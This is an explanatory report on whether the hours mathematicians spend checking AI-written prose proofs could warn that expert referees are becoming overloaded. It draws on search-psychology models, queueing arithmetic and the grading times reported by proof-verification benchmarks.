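# Time spent checking AI-written proofs as an early warning that experts are overloaded

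## The proposal to time the checking of AI proofs

When a language model writes a mathematical proof in ordinary prose, a mathematician has to check it. This takes hours, and a long argument can take far more. The proposal is to record the checking time and compare it across generations of models. If proofs of the same length and difficulty take experts longer to check with each new generation, that would be an early warning that experts may be nearing the point where they start to miss errors.

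Checking time is an attractive measure because hours are easier to count than missed errors. A mathematician who has accepted a false proof does not know it is false, and the mistake comes to light later, when somebody tries to build on the result, or never. Even a crude indirect measure would be useful if it gave an earlier warning. Nobody seems to have published one. There are scattered figures on how long people spent on particular AI proofs, but no series that times comparable checks across successive generations of models.

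Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* raised the worry behind the proposal, that subtly wrong proofs from language models might soon overwhelm the people available to check them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that "our institutions and the profession are not adapting." In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, a feature for *Nature*, Castelvecchi (2026) interviewed Thang Luong, who heads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind. The team was working towards proofs a hundred pages long, a prospect Luong called a mixed blessing. Neither Litt nor Luong suggested timing the checks. That idea is an inference from the complaint, based on the reasoning that if checking is getting harder, it should take more hours.

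### What a referee does

A proof is a series of statements that starts from definitions, assumptions and known theorems and ends at the claim, with each statement following from earlier ones. Hardly any published proof spells out every step. Authors skip what an expert can fill in, and they cite earlier papers for results that others have proved. A referee, the expert whom a journal or benchmark asks to judge the proof, has to follow each step and fill in the missing ones. The referee also has to check whether the cited theorems cover the case at hand and look for cases the argument leaves out, such as *x* = *y* when a line divides by *x* − *y*.

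*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), a survey from Stanford's mathematics department, divides checking into two stages. The referee first suspects a step, then determines whether it contains a real and fatal error. The second stage takes time even when the step is sound, and that time counts toward the total. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an extreme case. Early reviewers of one proof objected that a condition in a lemma was reversed. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was correct for the altered formula but did not apply to the real one, and the reviewers withdrew it.

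A wrong proof can look right because the flaw may take up very little of the page. Liu notes that three newly released OpenAI manuscripts were taken down within days in October 2026 because of a sign error. Scientific American describes two patterns: models cite a known result as though it were stronger than it is, and they put a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, where readers are least alert. Liu gives an example of the first. An AI agent named Rethlas needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Its instructions required it to quote every outside result in full, so it avoided the book and cited a survey article by two of the book's authors. The survey's theorem rests on the one in the book, but its statement leaves out the assertion that the proof needed. The mistake was small and the proof otherwise held, but only a reader who opened the survey and compared the wording would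 have caught it.

The polish of an AI-written proof gives a referee little help in judging whether it is correct. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an automated checker on 21 proofs that experts had judged valid or invalid, and the invalid ones presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking structure. Lauren Williams of Harvard, an organiser of First Proof, a benchmark that sets models unpublished research problems, said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that about nine times in ten a model will write out a solution, and it will sound confident. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, another organiser, said of the errors in the first round that no person who understood the words would make them. That is a problem for referees, who learn where to look for errors largely from years of seeing the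 mistakes people make.

### Prose proofs and formal proofs

The proposal concerns prose proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical language for a person to read. A formal proof, by contrast, is code that a human or machine writes in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that each step follows the rules of logic. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a proof that passes this check without relying on anything unproved could be false only if the checking program has a fault. Nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it or spend hours following the steps.

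Even proofs checked in Lean need some human work. Lean accepts a placeholder that tells it to assume a result without proof, and one audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that had compiled because they used it. A computer can search for such placeholders. It is harder to check that the statement in the code is the one the mathematician had in mind, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as coded. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* gives an example from kinetic theory, the mathematics of gases. Lean had accepted a theorem about a certain class of functions, but a human reviewer then noticed that the class contained only the zero function, which made the theorem true but trivial.

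People still read prose proofs partly because most model-written mathematics comes with nothing else. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source language models, observes that famous results tend to come with some means of checking them, such as a formal version, and that most other results do not. In May 2026 Luong told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize," but that soon became outdated. In August OpenAI published ten research results, each with a Lean certificate, and by early September Baker (2026) was writing about a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. This rapid progress on leading results has still left many others unchecked. About half of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October were unverified, according to Liu.

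The other reason people will keep reading prose proofs is that mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, proposes that a proof no human can properly explain should count as incomplete, even with a formal certificate. But where a faithful formal version exists, a tired reader may fail to understand the theorem but can no longer let a false one through. The proposal to time checks therefore matters most for prose proofs that have no formal counterpart.

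### What models can do, and what that does to the pile

As of late 2026, AI systems prove theorems at the highest level of mathematics. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) mentions proofs of the generalized Riemann hypothesis "and problems of similar stature". This progress took less than a year and a half. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In February 2026, the best systems solved about half of the ten research problems in the first round of First Proof. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how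 the prime numbers are distributed.

AI-written proofs grew longer as the models became more capable. Castelvecchi reported in May that models could produce proofs of three or four pages at most, and Luong said that a hundred pages was out of reach for now. According to Liu, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript on 23 August that an internal version of Claude had produced under Alpöge's direction.

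Proofs have also become easy to produce, and as Liu puts it, "Verification has become the expensive step." Craven (2026), a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, could probably now produce two papers a day on minor but useful questions, according to *Where will all the papers go?*, and read them closely enough to believe that any remaining errors were "quite subtle". If authors remove the obvious mistakes before sharing a paper, referees are left with only the difficult ones. Meanwhile, the number of mathematics papers posted each month to arXiv, the main public server for new work, rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, and the supply of qualified referees did not grow to match.

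### The terms of the proposal

Checking time is the number of hours a qualified person works on a proof before deciding whether it is correct. It excludes the time a paper spends waiting. If a referee holds a manuscript for four months but spends two days reading it, the checking time is two days.

Even a quantity as simple as checking time is hard to determine from the usual accounts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, worked with ChatGPT on a 1983 problem about an optimization method. The model kept producing wrong proofs with useful beginnings. Ryu checked each one and fed the correct parts back to the model. After about twelve hours over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version. Readers can't tell from this account how much of that time went to checking and how much to discovery.

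The term "verdict" also needs a careful definition, because a check can end without establishing whether a proof is correct. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a confirmed error from three lesser findings: a necessary step that lacks sufficient justification, an omission that a reader can repair without changing the claim, and a check that was not deep enough to support a judgment either way. One of OpenAI's ten August results received the third finding. A specialist found no error but judged several passages of analysis too compressed for anyone to verify in full, and asked for major revision. A record that left out the time spent on such checks would miss the proofs that gave readers the most trouble.

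Raw hours are also hard to compare, because checking should take longer when the proof is longer, the problem is deeper or the reader is new to the field. Adjusted checking time corrects for the proof's length, the problem's difficulty and the individual reader. The proposal compares this adjusted time across model generations, where a generation is a set of models of similar ability released at about the same time, such as the leading models of one half-year. It looks for changes such as the same specialists needing an hour a page for one generation's proofs and two hours a page for the next generation's, on problems of matched difficulty.

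The time experts spend checking AI-written proofs is meant to predict missed errors. A missed error is a flaw that invalidates a proof and that the reader does not find before accepting the proof. Typos and repairable omissions do not count. Experts are overloaded when they lack the time or capacity to find the errors they used to find. A leading signal is a measurement that changes before the failure it should warn of, as a fuel gauge falls before an engine stalls.

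A count of the errors people find is an unreliable warning sign, because it can fall either when proofs improve or when checkers miss more errors. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes an example in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had an AI model search arXiv papers for counterexamples to their main theorems. The model flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5% of 137 papers from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason for the drop is that authors now run an AI check before posting. But more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and a model may have a harder time finding errors in an AI-written argument. A drop in the errors found by human referees would be just as ambiguous.

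### One hard proof or a long queue

Experts can be overloaded in two ways. A single proof may be so difficult that a referee with the right training and a free month still cannot keep the argument in mind well enough to see where it fails. Or each proof may be manageable, but there are too many of them. Craven expects the most qualified people to get so many requests that they either take on too many papers or refuse more often than before.

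In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) predict that there will not be enough human attention to keep up with AI-written proofs. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that a theorem earns belief through a social process, as people read it, criticise it and use it, and that this process depends on a limited supply of attention. They now call OpenAI's 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution". Their fierce polemic also covers formal proof, where it is much less convincing about correctness, but the point about attention does not depend on that part. Tao, who is far friendlier to the technology, expects AI-generated proofs to pile up faster than anyone can verify them and to overwhelm a volunteer review system.

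A proof that is too hard should take longer to check, at least until the reader gives up. A long queue may instead shorten the time spent on each proof, since a referee with six papers waiting has reason to hurry. Errors could then slip through while checking time was falling.

Whether the proposal works depends on two questions. The first is whether anyone can track adjusted checking time across model generations, since the problems, the length of the proofs and often the readers change along with the models. The second is whether checking time would change before readers began to miss errors. This is harder to answer because it requires knowing which errors they missed.

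## What a change in checking time can and cannot mean

To track adjusted checking time across model generations, somebody has to separate the generation's share of the hours from everything else that makes a proof slow to check. In principle a regression can do this. For each check, it treats the logarithm of the hours as a sum:

log(hours) = constant + *a* × log(length) + *b* × difficulty + reader effect + generation effect

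Individual checks will vary around this sum. The proposed signal is the generation effect, which is the average amount left over for one generation's proofs after accounting for the other terms. Because the effect is on a logarithmic scale, a rise of 0.22 means about 25% more hours, and a rise of 0.69 means about twice as many.

Psychologists have long used similar equations for tests. *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) gives the standard version, in which the logarithm of a person's response time equals the time the question requires, minus the person's speed, plus random error. A few very long response times skew the data, and taking logarithms reduces the skew. *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018) traces the practice back at least to a 1983 study by Thissen and mentions a 2005 model by Beck that added question length.

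The coefficient *a* describes how checking hours grow with proof length. If *a* is 1, doubling the length doubles the checking time. If *a* is 1.5, doubling the length nearly triples the time, which might happen when readers have to keep many earlier steps in mind. Length is only a rough measure of the work, because a short proof can be slow to verify if one sentence compresses a whole case check, as in an example from *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026).

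The adjustment for difficulty has to use the difficulty of the problem, rated by someone who doesn't know how long the check took. If the rating measured how hard the proof was to follow, and a new generation wrote proofs that were harder to follow, the adjustment would remove the very change the proposal is meant to detect. Even a good rating of the problem leaves much of the difference in checking times unexplained. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) compares two questions from PISA, an international test of school students, that were about equally hard to get right. For a student of average speed, the predicted median times were 45 seconds and 183 seconds. Two mathematical problems with the same difficulty rating could differ just as much in how long their proofs take to check.

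The reader effect accounts for differences in how fast people work. Estimating it requires the same people to check proofs from several generations. Otherwise, if one group reads the proofs of 2025 and a slower group reads those of 2026, the slower reading will look like a generation effect. A person's pace can also change. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) presents a model in which each test-taker can speed up or slow down partway through a test, and a referee may well do the same over fifty AI-written proofs.

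### From hours to missed errors

Even a perfectly estimated generation effect is only a number of hours. A simple model shows how loosely hours and missed errors can be connected. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a proof contains one fatal flaw, and the chance that a reader finds it within *t* hours is

1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *τ* (the Greek letter tau) is the average number of hours a reader would need to find the flaw if they never gave up, so a larger *τ* means a better-hidden flaw. With *τ* = 2, a reader who gives up after 4 hours misses the flaw 14% of the time.

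Suppose the next generation's flaws are twice as well hidden, so that *τ* = 4. The reader would then need 8 hours to keep the miss rate at 14%. If the reader spends only 5 hours, recorded checking time rises by 25% and the miss rate rises to 29%. If the reader still stops at 4 hours, recorded checking time does not change and the miss rate rises to 37%. Checking time therefore works as a warning only while readers are willing to spend more time.

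| How well the flaw is hidden (*τ*) | Reader gives up after | Change in recorded time | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 hours | starting point | 14% |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | +100% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 5 hours | +25% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | none | 37% |
| 2.5 hours | 5 hours | +25% | 14% |
| 2 hours | 5 hours | +25% | 8% |

Three rows of the table have the same 25% increase in checking time. In one, the miss rate has doubled. In another, the flaws are slightly better hidden, but the extra time has kept the miss rate from rising. In the last, the flaws are no better hidden and the reader has become more careful. The miss rate depends only on the ratio *t*/*τ*, so these cases can't be told apart from a record of hours, which contains only *t*.

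These recorded times are for proofs in which the reader stops without finding a flaw. When a reader does find one, the check ends early, and those shorter times also provide some information. If *τ* doubles and the reader keeps to the 4-hour limit, the average time to find the flaws that the reader catches rises from 1.4 to 1.7 hours. This increase is small, and detecting it would take many rejected proofs, but it would appear even if readers refused to work any longer.

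The exponential curve comes from research on visual search. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger fitted it to the responses of 416 airport screeners in *Two-component model of security inspection*. Each screener judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb, and the curves fitted well, with an average r² just above 0.8 (1 would be a perfect fit). The study distinguishes errors that more time would prevent, such as missing a bomb because the screener hasn't yet looked at the right corner of the bag, from errors that it would not, such as looking straight at the bomb and taking it for a radio.

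A referee can also examine a false step and believe it. The model can allow for this by capping the share of flaws that the reader is able to recognise. Suppose the cap is 95% for one generation's proofs and 80% for the next, while *τ* stays at 2 and the reader stops at 4 hours both times. Misses rise from 18% to 31%, but the time spent on accepted proofs stays the same.

Ghylin and colleagues also found that faster checking can be more accurate. Screeners who had practised on a training program found the bombs in 5.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 seconds for the others, and were much better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Referees who learn what AI errors look like could speed up in the same way. Their experience grows as new generations of AI arrive, so the effect of this learning could easily appear in the regression as a change in the proofs.

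### When people stop looking

Psychologists call the underlying problem the speed–accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes a 1911 experiment in which Henmon showed people pairs of lines and asked which was longer. Their accuracy varied with the time they took. The usual explanation is based on Abraham Wald's statistical procedure for deciding whether a batch of goods has too many defects, in which an inspector samples items one at a time until the evidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate.

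An average response time therefore mixes the difficulty of the task with the threshold people chose. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* concludes that neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability. In the laboratory, experimenters can control the threshold, for example by setting deadlines. A journal editor can't control a volunteer referee's threshold and usually doesn't know what it was.

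The proposal depends on people raising their effort in step with the difficulty of the search, but on the whole they don't. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes experiments in which people gave up early on more crowded displays, so their search times rose less than they would have if accuracy had stayed constant.

Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, measured how far people adjust their search time when nobody tells them what they have missed, as is usually the case for referees. Students looked for a letter C with a gap at the top among 24 Cs. The experimenters used an eye tracker to make the target appear where the student was looking, after 2 seconds in one block of trials and after 4 in another. Students took 1.85 seconds longer to find the target in the slower block. When there was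 no target, they searched only 0.65 seconds longer before giving up, about a third of that increase. The invented reader who goes from 4 hours to 5 when 8 are needed makes a similar adjustment, a quarter of the increase needed.

Other experiments found even less adjustment. Hunt and colleagues (*Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2023 Meeting*) reported no relationship between how much longer people searched before giving up and how much the extra time helped them find the target. *How did I miss that* reports that when easy and hard targets are mixed, people tend to quit at a time that suits the easy ones and miss more of the hard ones. A referee who has just rejected several proofs for blatant errors could likewise stop too soon on a proof with a subtle error.

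### How checking a proof differs

These experiments lasted seconds, and the participants knew what they were looking for, whereas a referee doesn't know what form a flaw will take. When a step is missing, the referee has to work out which justification the author meant before judging whether it holds (Inglis and Alcock, *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*). The eight mathematicians Weber (2008) observed for *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* also tried examples and built their own rigorous arguments.

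Even the correct verdict on a proof is less certain than in a laboratory test of baggage screening, where the experimenter knows which bags contain a bomb. Inglis and Alcock point out that Weber's eight mathematicians agreed unanimously on only two of four fairly simple proofs. One or two of them dissented on each of the other two. Researchers have to settle which steps are errors before they can count the errors that checkers missed in research papers.

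The exponential model also assumes that the reader has no memory, so the fifth hour is as likely to reveal the flaw as the first. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets* treats memory-free search as one extreme and exhaustive search, which covers every region, as the other. Referees follow neither pattern. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them editors of mathematics journals. They reported that referees seldom read line by line and instead go to the key places, which they often know in advance, and to anything that looks suspicious. Referees will probably find a flaw in a key lemma early, but a flaw in a routine calculation could survive many hours of reading elsewhere in the proof. Scientific American reported that models tend to leave their flaws in routine calculations.

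Greiffenhagen adds that referees rarely find plain mistakes but often meet passages they cannot follow, and the author then tries to fill the gap. Two referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and emailed him questions every day. The person who submits an AI-written proof may be unable to answer such questions. The referee would then have to fill the gaps alone, and checking time would rise even if the proof contained no flaw.

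Referees also take an author's track record into account. If they do the same with models, they will read proofs from a generation with a good reputation less carefully, and those proofs will seem easier to check. The laboratory results are good evidence that people do not search to a constant standard of accuracy, but they can't give a value of *τ* for a research paper, or even show that the curve has the same shape.

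### More correct proofs, longer averages

Average checking time can rise because the proofs have improved. Suppose a correct proof takes 4 hours to check, because the referee has to go through all of it, and a flawed one takes 1.5 hours, because the referee stops at the first fatal error. If the share of correct proofs rises from 20% to 70%, the average check goes from 2 hours to 3.25. That is an increase of more than 60%, although no proof has become harder to check and nobody is overloaded.

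The difference between the two kinds of check is realistic. In an ordinary version of the search for the letter C, students took 6.2 seconds when the target was there and 11.9 seconds when it was not. People also stop searching sooner after a first success, as Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Satisfaction of search*. Participants had to find every face hidden in photographs of forests. They searched for 12.8 seconds when they found an easy face but missed a hard one, and for 16.5 seconds when the only face was a hard one and they missed it. Eighteen radiologists who took the test found 69% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 50% of those that appeared with an easy one.

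A referee has a better reason than these radiologists to stop after finding one error, because a single fatal error is enough to reject a proof. But any other errors stay in the manuscript, and the author may fix only the one in the report. The time needed to check the revision then depends on how far the referee got in the first round.

Keeping separate averages for accepted and rejected proofs removes most of the distortion, but not all of it, because the accepted proofs will include false ones that the referee missed.

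As correct proofs become common, readers may also check each one less thoroughly. People miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate, corrected for false alarms, was 58% when half the displays contained a target and 40% when a tenth did. One explanation is that people learn to quit sooner. Another, proposed in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, is that their attention drifts. The difference matters for the proposal because a referee who quits sooner records fewer hours, while one whose mind wanders may record just as many.

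Spending more time on checking does not guarantee that experts will catch rare errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss those targets.

In the example with 70% correct proofs, suppose readers grow complacent and spend 3 hours on a correct proof instead of 4. The average over all proofs is still 2.55 hours, above the original 2. With *τ* = 2, readers now miss 22% of flaws instead of 14%. Average checking time has risen because a larger share of the proofs are correct, while more flaws are missed because readers are less careful.

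### Abandoned checks

Some checks end without a verdict. The human judges who graded AI-written proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too complex or convoluted. Allowing this is sensible for grading, but in a study of checking time, abstentions can hide a real increase.

Suppose five of ten proofs take 3 hours each to check and the other five take 10, so the true average is 6.5 hours. If referees quit after 8 hours, a study that drops the abandoned checks gets an average of 3 hours, and one that enters them as 8 hours each gets 5.5. If the next generation of AI produces seven proofs out of ten that need 10 hours, the true average rises to 7.9 hours, but the average without the abandoned checks is still 3.

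When a referee abandons a check after 8 hours, the record shows only that the full check would have taken longer. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The methods they use for patients who leave a medical trial can treat the abandoned check as "more than 8 hours". The standard versions of these methods assume that people who drop out would otherwise have fared like those who stay, which is false if referees quit because a proof is going badly. A study should therefore also report the share of checks that were abandoned, which could rise even if the average time for completed checks did not change.

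Similarly, when a referee accepts a false proof after 4 hours, the record shows only that finding the flaw would have taken longer.

### When the queue sets the hours

So far the reader has been free to decide when to stop. With many proofs waiting, the queue can make that decision. Referees can keep up only if

proofs arriving per week × hours per proof < referee hours available per week

Suppose referees have 100 hours a week between them and spend 4 hours on each proof. Twenty proofs a week would take 80 hours. Thirty would take 120, so the backlog would grow by five proofs a week. To check all thirty, the referees would have to cut the time per proof to 3 hours and 20 minutes, a fall of 17%. With *τ* = 2, the share of flaws they miss would rise from 14% to 19%. If the flaws had also become twice as hard to find, the share missed would rise to 43%, with the same 17% fall in checking time.

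arXiv received 56% more mathematics papers in August 2026 than in January. If every paper had gone to referees, and the referees' total hours had not changed, each paper would have received about a third less time in August.

Real queues are less regular than this. *ADAPT* (2026), a simulation of academic publishing, draws review times from a lopsided distribution, so a few reviews take very long. Those few can cause a backlog even when the average load is manageable. Reviewers can also withdraw, which reduces the hours available and, in the economic model of *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), makes the loss of verified knowledge worse. The same paper distinguishes the depth of a review from the hours it takes, because a broad project can need more time even when the reviewer examines it less deeply.

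*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total hours spent reviewing AI-written submissions in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Each submission reviewed gets the time it needs, and the rest wait or never enter review. Overload then causes a visible backlog rather than an unnoticed decline in the quality of review. Under such a cap, the length of the queue would be a better warning than the hours spent per proof.

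The warning might also have to come early. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models journals that sometimes endorse worthless papers. In the model, genuine authors keep submitting while the load of such papers is low, but their participation collapses abruptly once the load passes a certain point. A slow drift in average checking time could look harmless until shortly before the collapse.

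Editors can also shorten the queue by limiting submissions. According to *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026), arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026, and *The Accounting Review* limits an author to eight new submissions in 24 months. If mathematics journals set similar limits, their referees could go back to spending 4 hours on a proof instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes. Recorded checking time would then rise because the overload had eased.

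## Grading studies that recorded experts' hours

Most published figures on how long people take to check AI-written proofs come from projects that aim to automate the checking. Researchers who want to train or test an AI grader need proofs that human experts have already judged, and six groups published collections of such proofs in 2025 and 2026. Two of the groups also reported how many hours their experts worked. The proofs those experts graded came from models released in 2025, so the figures are already out of date.

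### Ninety minutes for an olympiad proof

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. The team, at Salesforce AI Research, collected 80 problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the US and Canada. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution to each problem, divided into steps. The team discarded some solutions, including those with a few long, dense steps, and kept 200, with 1,860 steps in all.

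Turing, a company that employs mathematical experts, supplied 52 annotators, of whom 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions and could use the internet, computer algebra and language models. Each AI solution went through an initial grading and then three rounds of review. On average, the grading took 90 minutes and the review took 63. A single solution could take up to four hours.

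These averages fit the reported total of "over 500 hours". Adding 90 and 63 gives 153 minutes per solution, or 510 hours for 200 solutions. This suggests that the 63 minutes cover all three review rounds together, because 63 minutes for each round would have brought the total to 930 hours. The average solution had 9.3 steps, so the first reader spent just under 10 minutes per step, and all the readers together spent about 16.

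The first reader's 90 minutes is the figure to compare with other studies. The reviewers took about 21 minutes a round, but they started from somebody else's verdict, and the averages don't show how much of the proof they reread.

Much of the 90 minutes was due to the grading rules. When a solution used a known theorem, the annotator had to confirm that the theorem's assumptions held and that its conclusion was stated and applied correctly. When a solution dismissed a second case as similar to the first, the annotator had to work out whether the same argument applied. This care helped the human annotators catch a mistake on one IMO shortlist problem, where Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. An AI grader accepted the step.

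Annotators also had to mark every step, even after a fatal error, so they could not save time on flawed proofs by stopping early. Flawed proofs may still have taken less time to check, because any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong, and annotators could mark such steps quickly. The paper's accuracy rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct.

Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators a fixed list of duties and had others review the result. They also told the annotators how thorough to be, which journals leave to the referee. If another team repeated the exercise with the same rules and newer models, a change in the hours would be easier to interpret than a change in journal referees' hours.

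The reported averages pool the three models, even though their results differed a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, and the other two together produced 38 out of 128. In the paper's comparison, AI graders found Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily and Gemini 2.5 Pro's least easily. If the same is true of human readers, the errors of stronger models would take longer to find. But this comparison treats the human verdicts as correct, so it leaves out any false step that the annotators and reviewers all accepted.

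Discarding the dense solutions probably removed some of the slowest ones to read. If later models wrote denser proofs, the same filter would remove more of them, and the average time spent grading the rest could stay flat.

### Quicker readings of whole proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, report twice as many hours but much less time per proof. They gave 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The models produced more than 1,300 full proofs. The 48 evaluators all had doctoral-level training and graded only problems in areas where they had published. For each proof they gave a score between 0 and 1, a justification and a marked-up copy showing the errors. The work took more than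 1,000 hours.

Dividing 1,000 hours by 1,300 proofs gives 46 minutes per proof, which can include more than one reading. Two experts graded each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. The average reading probably took between about 23 minutes, if every proof had two readers, and 46 minutes, if every proof had one. It was nearer 23 if most proofs had two. The experts also revised grading criteria that AI models had drafted, so if the 1,000 hours include that work, the readings were shorter than these estimates.

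Evaluators seem to have received all five attempts at a problem together. If so, two experts per problem would each have spent a little under two hours on a set of five proofs. Much of that time would have gone into understanding the problem, which an expert has to do only once. Experts logging their hours would then record most of this time under whichever model's proof they read first, so a comparison between models would need a random reading order.

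*The Open Proof Corpus*, published in June 2025, is much larger. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. The proofs came from six models, including o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the problems were at high-school contest level. The judges had to mark each proof correct or incorrect and briefly justify the verdict.

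The paper doesn't report the time spent per proof, but the schedule limits what it could have been. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, for a total of roughly 5,570 gradings. If all thirteen judges had worked 40 hours a week for the whole four weeks, they would have averaged 22 minutes per grading. The real average was probably lower, since some judges graded far fewer proofs than others. The organisers designed the process for speed, assuming that judges could not reasonably spend hours on each problem.

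The double grading also gives a rough idea of how often these quick readings went wrong. The two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs. If each judge gives the wrong verdict with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

This gives *p* ≈ 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The proposal needs both a reading time and an error rate for the same readers, so even these rough figures are useful. But 5% is probably too low, because a well-hidden flaw is likely to fool both judges, and the formula then counts their agreement mostly as evidence that they were right.

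Judges flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain, not counting the proofs on which they abstained.

| Study | Models (selection) | Judges' task | Proofs | One reading | All readers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | correct or incorrect | 5,062 | 22 minutes or less (estimated from the schedule) | 25 minutes or less |
| Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | mark every step | 200 | 90 minutes (reported) | 153 minutes |
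| Gonzalez and colleagues | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | score the proof and locate errors | over 1,300 | 23 to 46 minutes (from total hours) | about 46 minutes |

### Why the figures do not form a trend

In order of publication, the figures appear to show the time per reading rising about fourfold during 2025 and then falling by at least half. The proofs can't have changed like that. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both of the first two studies, so part of the rise was measured on the same model's proofs.

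The studies differed most in the judges' tasks. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* were told to accept a proof that would earn at least five points out of seven, which allowed for a small computational slip or an easy missing case. Pandit and colleagues counted a whole solution as wrong if one step was wrong, and required annotators to give a verdict on every step. A judge using the looser standard can pass over a gap that one of Pandit's annotators would spend several minutes on.

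Differences in the problems are harder to correct for, because benchmark builders choose problems to suit current models. *The Open Proof Corpus* aimed for problems that the models would fail about half the time, and added more from international contests when the first results on national ones were about 65% correct. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dropped problems when an AI checker consistently judged the models' proofs correct. It also kept the proofs on which repeated AI checks disagreed, and these are probably slow for people to grade too. Selecting problems this way is good practice for a benchmark, but it means that stronger models tend to get harder problems. The adjustment formula can separate difficulty from model generation only if several generations attempt some of the same problems.

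Introducing an AI aid partway through a study can change how long grading takes. After several hundred gradings, *The Open Proof Corpus* began showing judges a summary of each proof, written by o4-mini, with a list of possible flaws. Judges reported that this made them considerably faster and better at finding errors. About halfway through the project, DeepSeek's R1 replaced Grok-3-mini among the models. R1's proofs therefore probably all came with summaries, while some of Grok-3-mini's did not. If anyone had timed the judges, R1's proofs could have looked easier to check just because of the summaries.

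Models also have writing habits that affect reading time without making the mathematics harder. In 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the same collection, the model wrote that it couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of these came from o3. A judge can reject such a solution almost at once. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist, often where geometry was irrelevant and always at a point where it seemed to be stuck. A judge who had noticed this pattern would know where to look for the flaw. If the next model drops either habit, its flawed proofs will take longer to reject.

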